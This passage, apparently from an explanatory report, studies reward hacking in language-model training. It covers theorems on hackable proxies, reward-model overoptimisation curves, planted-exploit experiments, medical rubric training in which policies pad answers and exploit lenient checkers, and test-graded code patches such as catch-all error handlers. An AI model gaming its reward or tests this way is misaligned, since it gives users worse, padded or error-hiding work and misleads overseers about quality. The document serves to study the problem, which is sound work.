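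The main result of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. If policies can vary freely in how often they take each action, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks them all equal. Restricting attention to policies that are nearly the best does not help. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that is neither a copy nor a constant does exist. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem: the policies must differ from one another in more than one direction.)

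Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition also counts excellent policies with a low proxy reward that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues wrote proxies by hand for several simulated environments. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

### Choosing the best of sixteen

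How much quality an imperfect score costs is easiest to work out for a very simple optimiser, one that generates several drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. Let each draft's true quality $V$ come from a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The checker adds an independent error $X$ from the same distribution, so the score is $U = V + X$. By a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the expected quality of a draft with score $u$ is

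$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{u}{2}.$$

The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best score averages about 2.5, but only half of that, 1.25, is quality. With perfect measurement, the chosen draft's quality would average 1.77. The chosen draft is still much better than average, and choosing from more drafts helps further. With 1,000 drafts, the best score averages about 4.6 and that draft's quality about 2.3.

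The example assumes that the checker's error is unrelated to the quality of the draft and that huge errors are extremely rare. If both were true of professional checkers, there would be little reason to worry about their errors, but either assumption can fail.

Suppose the score measures only form, but substance counts twice as much as form towards true quality. Suppose also that form and substance have a correlation of −0.6, because words used for form leave fewer for substance. Choosing the best of 16 drafts by form raises form by 1.77 and lowers substance by $0.6 \times 1.77 = 1.06$. Quality changes by $1.77 - 2 \times 1.06$, or about −0.35, so the chosen draft is worse than one picked at random. With no correlation, substance would stay at its average and quality would rise by 1.77. In work by people the correlation is probably positive, which is why form seems reasonable to measure.

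### Very large errors

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an extreme form, in which the proxy reward grows without limit but true quality ends up no better than before training. Whether this happens depends on how quickly large errors in the proxy reward become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

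Suppose a fault in the checker occasionally adds a bonus to a draft's score, and bonuses of every size turn up now and then. Among very many drafts, the highest score then almost certainly belongs to a draft of ordinary quality with a huge bonus. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings expected quality back to the average. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises indefinitely, as in the example with 16 drafts.

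Developers often try to contain bad rewards by keeping the new policy close to the old one. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ are the probabilities that the new and old policies give to output $x$. Training then maximises the reward minus a multiple of this distance.

The KL penalty fails when the error has heavy tails. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, so an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in a hundred has an average reward more than 10 points higher, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. One that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains at least as much, at a KL divergence of only 0.0003, compared with 1.84 for choosing the best of 16. Almost all of this policy's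 outputs are the same as before, so their true quality is unchanged.

This result concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. For the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by another language model looked roughly normally distributed. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

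A score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail, so rubrics and pass-or-fail tests avoid this problem. Rewards for speed or profit have no natural ceiling. A designer can limit them to a fixed range, but an agent that trades shares may then get the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that harder selection keeps improving quality if the error depends on quality, even when it averages zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the checker scores very good and very bad drafts exactly and makes errors only on middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. Those errors have a standard deviation of 2, so nearly all the very highest scores belong to middling drafts with large positive errors. They put the expected quality of the highest-scoring draft at 0 in the limit. It is actually 1, because better middling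 drafts need smaller errors to reach the same score, but their conclusion that harder selection stops helping still holds.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the standard measurements of this effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They optimised language models against these proxies, using reinforcement learning or choosing the best of $n$ answers, and tracked the gold model's scores.

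The proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-$n$ formula the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it is back where it began. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

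Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Many current implementations of GRPO leave the penalty out, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

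Independent, normally distributed noise, as in the example with 16 drafts, cannot produce a falling curve, though heavy-tailed noise could. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it long after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, which is compatible with Gao and colleagues' account.

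The most important limitation for professional work is that these experiments treat the gold model as the standard of quality. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. If the gold model does not score governing law, a policy can reach the top of the gold curve while writing contracts under the wrong law. Losses from such omissions would add to those shown in the curves.

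Later work has extended the curves to methods that adjust the policy directly from comparisons, without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline from over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

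Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe neatly. In their model, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the designer allows. Beyond a divergence of about $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to use. They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold scores closely. For the smallest proxies, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well.

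Both forms grow very slowly. Increasing the number of comparisons five hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%. The gold model was also right by definition, so each comparison carried some information about true quality. A million comparisons by people who never read the indemnity clause would give no information about the quality of indemnity clauses. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

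### Which exploits a policy learns

A flawed reward function usually allows many exploits, and the theorems do not say which of them training will find, or how soon. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports experiments on this. The company planted an exploit on purpose in the training of Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. Most prompts asked for a short text that followed rules a program could check, such as five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lower case and without commas. The reward was

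$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{visible}} + w\,R_{\text{hidden}},$$

where the visible part measured how well the text followed the rules and the hidden part was 1 if it contained a certain word, such as "silver". The prompts never mentioned the word. Each run lasted 100 updates.

In one set of runs, the prompt asked only for a story about an ancient forest, and the rewarded word varied between runs. The table shows how often each word appeared before training and how many updates it took for half the stories to contain it.

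| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Updates until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by the last update and was still rising. The frequencies of the three rarest words match 1, 2 and 3 occurrences in 640 stories, so their exact values mean little. But the general pattern follows from the formula for advantages. If one of 16 otherwise equal stories contains the rewarded word, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. The model rarely writes the word by chance, but each time it does, training strongly reinforces it. Training can't reinforce an exploit that the model never produces.

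Rewarding a word also changed other parts of the stories. When the rewarded word was "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "sword" by 7, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect suggests that the model had moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, in which a day of the week fits better. Unmeasured features can therefore change just because they tend to accompany a measured one.

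Another set of runs kept the hidden word and changed how the visible rules counted.

| Visible reward | Visible score during training | Updates until half the texts had the word |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | stays near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rises from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
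| Average over seven rules | rises from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the exploit fastest when it could not improve its visible score, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect. In both cases the texts get the same visible score, so their rewards differ only because of the hidden word. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up that difference, however small, as it did for the heading worth a hundredth of the points. When the visible score can still improve, both parts of the reward affect the same update, so the hidden word has less influence on it.

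Some obvious countermeasures backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which rules out "silver", and the exploit became more common because the rule made a good visible score harder to reach. In another test, the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours, and the exploit appeared at update 41 instead of update 64. Mentioning metals may have made "silver" more likely from the start. With the same instruction, the exploit appeared in a model with 3 billion parameters at update 53 instead of update 66.

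Prime Intellect concludes that reward hacking is a problem of training dynamics as well as of specification. That seems right, but specification still matters because every run rewarded the hidden word. Without that reward, there would have been no hack to learn. The post gives only one figure for each condition, so a difference such as 47 versus 51 updates may be chance. The models are also very small. The company has a commercial interest too, since it provides hosted training and the post invites readers to run similar experiments on that service with free credits.

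A planted word differs from an omitted criterion, but the same two factors apply to both. An outsider's rubric is often easy to satisfy, so a capable model may soon get full marks for almost every draft. The remaining differences in score, such as those caused by a grader's errors, then determine the direction of training. The other factor is frequency. "Tuesday" rarely appeared by accident in a story about a forest, but a model is likely to close a ticket without repairing anything, or copy a template without fitting it to the deal, in its first few attempts.

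## Medical and scientific answers graded against checklists

A medical answer can earn points it does not deserve because the checker misreads it or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, which also compiled PRBench. They trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended questions. Of their four main runs, two used 12,519 medical questions and two used 19,806 scientific ones.

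The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of about 110,000 questions with criteria that language models wrote. In the process that *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes, a model first drafts criteria for a question after reading a sample answer and some general principles. Another step merges the drafts of several models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Finally, a model studies two of the best answers and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. Medical questions end up with more than 30 criteria on average, and the paper doesn't describe a physician taking part at any stage.

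Medicine and science each had one training run with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong checker, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both checkers with a reference panel of three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained policy, the strong checker agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science, and in most of its errors it gave credit that the panel did not. The weak checker is also much cheaper to run, which is one reason developers use checkers like it.

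The panel took no part in training. It applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference between its score and the training score came from how the answers were judged. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1 when compared with medical and scientific experts' verdicts on about 3,200 criteria per subject. Macro-F1 measures agreement on a scale up to 100, giving equal weight to "met" and "not met". The strong checker scored about the same, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers in this comparison came from older GPT-4 models that had not trained on RubricHub, so it does not show how well the panel judges answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores from a checker.

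### Credit for criteria that the answers did not meet

A rising training reward can mean that the answers are improving or that the checker is making more mistakes in their favour. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 updates at the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit. For criterion $k$ of question $i$, let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training checker credits it now but did not 25 updates earlier, and 0 otherwise. Let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ for the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

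$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

If the checker newly credits criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the 3-point criterion is the only one that every panel model rejects, the rate is 30%. The measure is conservative because a criterion is left out of the numerator if even one panel model accepts it.

Under the weak checker, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Late in training, about two thirds of the newly credited weight in medicine was for criteria that no panel model marked as met. Under the strong checker, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak checker also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

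The rate covers only new credits, so 65% does not mean that two thirds of the whole reward was false. The rate could also rise partly because real learning slows down, leaving mostly borderline verdicts that flip between checks. But the panel's own scores also suggest a real problem. In the medical run with the weak checker, the reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by update 250 and ended at 0.36, while the training reward kept rising.

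HealthBench, which has separate questions and physicians' rubrics, provided an outside check. With the weak checker, the model's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at update 200, then fell to 0.277 by update 450. That drop is about a fifth of the gain, though Mahmoud and colleagues put it at a quarter. With the strong checker, the score reached 0.319 at update 350 and was still 0.316 at 450. Each configuration had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the difference between any two curves.

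The four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions, which fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Criterion | What the credited answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as all of it | 36.0% | Tells a patient with weak kidneys to stop metformin before a contrast scan and to restart it only after a kidney test | Tells her to stop metformin before the scan |
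| Something unstated counts as stated | 34.6% | Warns against ibuprofen because of the patient's kidney disease | Recommends paracetamol and never mentions ibuprofen |
| A related point counts as the exact one | 29.4% | Names a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause of the breathlessness | Says that heart and lung problems can cause breathlessness |

The grading instructions already required the checker to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing. The weak checker made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both, and those proportions barely changed during training. All three types favour an answer that mentions many relevant subjects without saying anything definite about them. In the metformin case, the missing half of the criterion is the instruction the patient needs after she gets home.

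### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Three leading models are expensive to consult at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalisation gap. They put the rubric for a question into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers. They then compute how probable each answer is for the same policy with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell^{\text{with}}$ and $\ell^{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

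$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left(\ell^{\text{without}} - \ell^{\text{with}}\right)$$

over all the answers to 300 questions. It is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are more probable when the rubric is there. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero.

In all four runs the gap followed the reference reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak checker, the gap stopped closing or widened again partway through training, and in every run its best point was within 100 updates of the reference reward's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the last update every time, so it did not show when the reference reward had peaked. Stopping late reduced the reference reward only slightly, however. Across the three policy sizes, picking the checkpoint by training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81% of reference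 reward, and picking it by the gap lost at most 0.13%.

In a check on this method, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had a reference reward of 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science when its instructions included the rubric. The policy trained with the weak checker, which did not see the rubric, never got above 0.38 in medicine and 0.36 in science. The model could therefore meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, and much of what it learned in training was probably which criteria to expect.

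The gap is measured against an answer written to the rubric, so it misses any aspect of quality the rubric omits. A policy can therefore close the gap while its answers get worse. In medicine, under the strong checker, the gap kept shrinking until the end of the run, but the answers had become worse in ways the rubrics did not measure.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the model before and after its medical training under the strong checker, using 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

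The two verdicts often clashed on the same question. On 432 questions both methods gave a clear majority, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
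| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The change in relevance reflects rounding. On the judges' scale, a correctness score of 5 means one or two minor errors, and a 3 means three or four errors.

Ratings fell less when the checker read the criteria better. When GPT-5.4 judged all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak checker and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the best run, science with the strong checker, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

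The judges without a rubric still had instructions that favoured short, accurate answers. They were told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Some of the preference for the base model must come from this wording. A physician might agree with these priorities, but the developers of the experiment chose them.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that model judges generally rate longer medical answers higher, even when comparing answers to the same question. In one collection, an answer twice as long placed 1.31 ranks better on average. A general preference for short answers is therefore less likely to be the only reason the panel preferred the base model.

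Holistic comparison also has faults. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score lower on the criteria most critical for safety. Completeness is also hard for models to judge. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested how well model judges could distinguish answers that clinicians considered complete from those they considered incomplete. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66, and neither worked examples nor finer rubrics helped. Clinicians might therefore not recognise the 1.07-point gain in completeness. The most serious limitation of Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment is that no physician gave a holistic verdict on the answers.

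### Why a list rewards adding more

The losses are consistent with how the rubrics distribute weight. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions by what the checker has to look for. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Of the total weight, 49.4% was for stating a specific fact, 17.9% for listing items such as symptoms, 11.3% for style, and 8.4% for safety advice such as telling the user to see a doctor.

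A simple calculation shows what this imbalance encourages. Suppose one version of an answer has an extra sentence. With probability $p$ the sentence meets a criterion worth $w$ points that the answer would otherwise miss. With probability $q$ it contains an error, and the rubric has an absence criterion worth $v$ points that catches a fraction $c$ of such errors. The expected change in points is

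$$p\,w - q\,c\,v.$$

Suppose $p = 10\%$, $q = 20\%$ and either kind of criterion is worth 5 points. If the rubric catches one error in twenty, the sentence has an expected gain of 0.5 points and an expected loss of 0.05, so training favours adding it. If the rubric deducted 5 points for every error, the expected loss would be 1 point and training would favour leaving the sentence out. The formula also omits the reader's time, which a rubric ignores if it has no criterion for length.

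The trained policy behaved much as this calculation predicts. Its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The weighted share of presence criteria they met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety advice, where a stock sentence about consulting a doctor is easy to add to any answer.

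Mahmoud and colleagues also counted factual claims in answers to 200 of the questions at eight points in training. They compared answers only with others to the same question, because hard questions tend to produce both low scores and many errors, which would otherwise hide the effect. Answers that met more presence criteria than usual for their question tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more false ones (0.20). Meeting absence criteria had no such link with length or the number of claims.

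The proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to presence criteria (−0.01). The extra errors therefore seem to come from answers containing more claims, rather than from each claim being more likely to be false. They still matter, because a patient may act on any one of them.

All of this evidence is correlational. The experiment did not include the direct test, which would have been to train a second policy on the same questions with more weight on errors. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this as future work.

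### Physicians' lists lean the same way

RubricHub fits the complaint that people outside the profession write the checkers, since language models wrote it for engineers. HealthBench should be different, because OpenAI compiled it over a year with 262 physicians. They had practised in 60 countries and, according to *TheraAgent* (2026), came from 26 medical fields. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that the 5,000 conversations are simulated. Some came from language models and others from people trying to make models fail, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

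The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, with a median of 11 and a total of 48,562, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A further 34 criteria, on which physicians agreed strongly, apply across many conversations. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% attention to the user's situation, 8% communication and 4% following instructions. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the weights for having no stated rationale and no formal link to medical evidence.

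Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who is afraid of needles and has to start insulin. An answer gets 5 points for explaining why she needs it, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 for made-up clinical information and 2 for being too technical. In a comparison that isn't in the documentation, a sprawling, technical answer that does all four things would score $20/22 = 0.91$, while a brief answer that leaves out her fear but is otherwise faultless would score $16/22 = 0.73$. That order may well be right, because the fear matters to her. But once the sprawling answer has lost its 2 points, it can double in length without losing any more.

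Mahmoud and colleagues found that HealthBench puts 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a similar split in a separate count of 41,180 criteria, of which 28,962 (70%) describe content to show and 12,218 (30%) describe content to avoid.

They also repeated the comparison of the trained and base models on HealthBench. The policy had not trained on these questions or rubrics.

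| | RubricHub, medical | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the criteria | language models | physicians |
| Weight on presence criteria | 90.2% | 76.1% |
| Weight on absence criteria | 8.6% | 22.5% |
| Average length, base and trained (characters) | 2,086 / 5,778 | 2,067 / 3,444 |
| Presence criteria met, base and trained | 27.6% / 42.5% | 40.6% / 49.3% |
| Absence criteria met, base and trained | 51.6% / 49.6% | 71.2% / 70.9% |
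| Change in factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Change in conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Change in overall rating | −1.02 | −0.24 |
| Verdicts with and without the rubric agree | 27.8% | 58.5% |

The effects are in the same direction throughout, but smaller. On the 718 conversations with clear majorities, judges preferred the trained model 68% of the time when they used the physicians' rubrics, but preferred the base model 57% of the time without them.

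Asking a model for more detail can raise its score even without training. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models wrote concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. The median detailed answer was roughly three or four times as long as the median concise one, and both models' scores rose with length. A request for detail changes the content as well as the length, so some of the gain may be deserved.

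For *WHBench* (2026), specialists answered questions on women's health in 94 words on average, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model. On HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, while the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.21 on its sample of the same test. Physicians in a hurry may well leave out things that their colleagues rightly want. But the checklists probably include more than physicians normally think worth saying, which is a likelier explanation for the scores than the small model being the better doctor.

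OpenAI seems to have noticed the problem. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a later test, HealthBench Professional, subtracts $2.94 \times 10^{-5}$ from the score for each character beyond 2,000. An answer of 5,778 characters would lose 0.11. The developers of MDIA, a system of cooperating medical models, found that answers below 2,000 characters scored worst because they lost items the rubrics reward. They responded to the penalty by telling the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and never to drop items such as doses and warning signs. This cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

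These results weaken the claim that checklists fail because their writers lack expertise. The largest loss in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was in conciseness, and an engineer with no medical training can see that an answer has nearly tripled in length. Relevance is only a little harder to judge. Judging correctness takes medical knowledge, but the physicians who wrote HealthBench had it and still gave most of the weight to what an answer should contain. The checklist format probably explains much of this, because even practitioners find it harder to list the ways an answer can fail than the things it should contain.

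The physicians' expertise may still have helped. They gave absence criteria more than twice the share of weight that the language models did, and their rubrics agreed with holistic judgement far more often. But the trained policy's answers were also much shorter on HealthBench, so the better agreement may have little to do with who wrote the criteria. Scoring a policy on physicians' rubrics does not show what happens when it trains on them.

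Adding absence criteria would also make grading harder. Checking that nothing in an answer is false requires medical knowledge, while checking that it mentions a drug only requires finding the name. Models also tend to grade their own HealthBench answers too generously, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this bias is stronger for negative criteria.

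### Clinicians who judged the trained models

In studies of rubric training, clinicians seldom judge the resulting answers. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), for instance, two medical experts rated the criteria, but model judges and benchmarks assessed the trained policy. Clinicians did judge the answers in two other studies, and both had more encouraging results than the panel's verdict.

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole consultations with simulated patients, some of whom withhold information or resist advice. The rubric covered diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and conversational style, with separate penalties for safety failures. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and original models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases overall,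 in 90.7% for the completeness of the information it gathered, and in 75.3% for its management plan.

Rubric training therefore doesn't have to produce answers that clinicians judge to be worse. But this experiment differs from Mahmoud and colleagues' in almost every respect, including the model, the task and the reward, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The penalties and the criterion for style may have stopped the answers from getting worse. The task may have helped too, because a model that needs a fact from a reluctant patient has to ask a good question, not pad its answer. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves.

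The other study is closer to the checklist experiment. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on decisions from hospital records. The model saw a patient's history up to a given point and had to answer a question about diagnosis or treatment. A language model wrote the rubric, and it could also see what the hospital did next. Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family physicians then compared the answers blind. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they preferred the trained model.

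| Trained model compared with | Surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Its own base model | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

These figures don't isolate the effect of rubric training, because the developers merged the trained model's weights with the base model's after reinforcement learning. Most of the gain in rubric score came from the merging. Training raised the score from 75.3% to 78.0%, and merging raised it to 84.9%.

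The four physicians also reviewed the rubrics, marking 89.1% of the criteria as relevant and adding only 1.2%. Their comments on the model's answers exposed omissions that this review had missed. The model repeatedly gave too little weight to advanced age, and it proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking, a real danger with opioids. Nagar and colleagues concluded that the rubrics needed explicit criteria for both.

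The trained model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and Nagar and colleagues attribute the difference to a reward that favours listing every clinical step. The surgeons liked this thoroughness, and one wrote that "missing something is medical negligence". The family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer tests, and one called exhaustive investigation "not the wisest" when resources are limited. A rubric with a single fixed weight for completeness could not satisfy both groups of practitioners.

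## Software patches graded by automated tests

In software, practitioners usually write the tests themselves. An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which records every change, and a few maintainers decide what goes in. A user who finds a fault describes it in an issue. A programmer who fixes the fault submits a patch (an edit to the code) in a pull request, which often includes tests of the new behaviour. A maintainer reads the pull request and either merges it or sends it back.

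AI developers reuse automated tests as a reward function for models that write patches. The people who wrote the tests knew the work, but they expected a maintainer to read the code as well, and nobody reads it when the tests alone set the reward.

### From an issue to a reward

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, established the format, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes. Each problem pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 Python repositories with the pull request that resolved it. The model receives the issue text and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The model's patch must pass both the tests that the old code failed (fail-to-pass) and those that it already passed (pass-to-pass).

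Let $F$ and $P$ be these two sets, and let $t(x)$ be 1 if patch $x$ passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. The reward is then

$$R(x) = \prod_{t \,\in\, F \cup P} t(x),$$

which is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software agents. Training takes a lot of tasks, and *SWE-rebench V2* presents more than 36,000 that an automated pipeline built from real repositories. A group of language models, not the maintainers, screened out the unsound ones.

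An all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for a partial fix. Rewarding the share of tests passed does, but that score can mislead. If a task has 2 new tests and 98 old ones that already pass, a patch that changes nothing scores 98% and a patch that completes half the fix scores 99%. Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to groups of tests that few patches pass. This makes better use of a project's existing tests, but it still can't reward qualities that no test checks.

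### What a maintainer looks for

A maintainer has to look after the code once she merges a patch, so she wants the patch to use the project's existing functions, follow its conventions, and be understandable to the next programmer. She also considers what else the change might affect and whether it goes beyond what the issue called for.

Tests written for one human patch check little of what makes a patch good. A test runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so forty lines copied from elsewhere in the project pass as easily as a single call to the original function. Tests can catch side effects, but their author chose the cases with one solution in mind, so they may miss the side effects of a different one.

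Suppose a function that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty, and the maintainers want it to return 0. A programmer adds a check for an empty list, along with a test. A model instead wraps the whole function in an error handler that returns 0 whenever anything goes wrong, and its patch also passes the test. But if a list contains a word by mistake, the function now returns 0 and hides the error. The programmer had no reason to test for that, because a check for an empty list couldn't cause it.

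As with the contract drafts, training favours the worse patch only if it scores better on average. A catch-all handler may score better because it also covers cases the model didn't foresee. Suppose, for illustration, that careful fixes pass 60% of the time, handlers pass 70%, and each makes up half of the attempts. The average reward is 0.65, so careful fixes have an average advantage of −0.05 and handlers +0.05, and the update makes handlers more common. Any gap in the handlers' favour would have the same effect.

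### What maintainers said about passing patches

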